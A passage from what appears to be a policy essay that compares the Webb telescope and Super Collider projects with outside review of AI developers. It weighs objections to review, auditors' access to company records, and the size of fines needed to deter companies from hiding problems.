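| 27 months, Webb | 86-fold | 10-fold |

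Even at the slower rate, a delay like Webb's would leave officials making rules for models that developers had long since replaced. Safeguards may also improve, so an 86-fold increase in task length does not make a model 86 times as dangerous. But an official with a 27-month-old assessment would have little idea whether safeguards had improved.

### Objections to outside review

Outside review takes up engineers' time, and developers may object that it slows their work, but at Webb delaying the review was more expensive. The project was spending over $1 million a day in 2010, so even stopping all work for the panel's 67 days, which did not happen, would have cost roughly $70 million. The panel raised the telescope's estimated cost by $1.4 billion, partly because of earlier delays that a prompt review might have prevented.

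The objection has more force for AI, because a company that waits may lose its lead to one that does not. A review can also go out of date while the reviewers are writing it. In 67 days, task length would grow about 1.4-fold at the faster rate. Reviewers who stay at the company and report as they go would cause less delay than a panel that starts from nothing. Applying the same rules to all large developers would reduce the competitive pressure, but not from foreign rivals the law doesn't cover.

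Critics of outside review also point out that reviewers see only what the developer lets them see. The records of both projects support this criticism, as does some AI research. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* cites a 2024 paper arguing that black-box access, in which a reviewer can only send a model inputs and read its outputs, is not enough for a rigorous audit. A legal right of access to records and staff would help, as would a rule that reviewers must publish any refusal. Even then, reviewers would need the company's engineers to explain its systems. Governments should therefore also collect evidence that does not pass through the developer. For example, outside researchers found the wiki where OpenAI's agents had posted thousands of messages, and an organization that suffers a breach may have its own server logs.

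A harder objection is that punishing bad news teaches people to hide it. In late 1989, when newspapers were reporting that the collider's price would rise, a top Energy Department official said the department would build it for $5.9 billion "or we are not going to build it at all", according to AIP. Anyone on the project who expected a higher cost had a reason to keep quiet. Members of Congress who wanted to cancel the collider later drew arguments from GAO's critical audits. Managers of other large projects could reasonably have concluded that it was dangerous to be candid about problems.

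But the collider also shows what happens to managers who cannot account for their spending. Webb's managers gave Congress very bad news in 2010 and 2011, and Congress kept paying. Two projects are too few to show which lesson is right, especially since much more of Webb's work was already done.

A government can reduce the incentive to hide trouble by punishing late reports more heavily than the trouble itself. It can't remove the incentive, because an honest report may still lead officials to delay a valuable model. Suppose such a delay would cost the developer $50 million, and officials would discover a hidden problem one time in four. The developer would save money on average by staying silent unless the fine for silence exceeded $200 million, because a quarter of that is $50 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too small on these figures. The EU's maximum of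 3% of worldwide turnover would be enough for a company with turnover above about $6.7 billion. This calculation leaves out damage to the company's reputation, which would also discourage silence. If private interviews raised the chance of discovery to one in two, a fine of just over $100 million would be enough.
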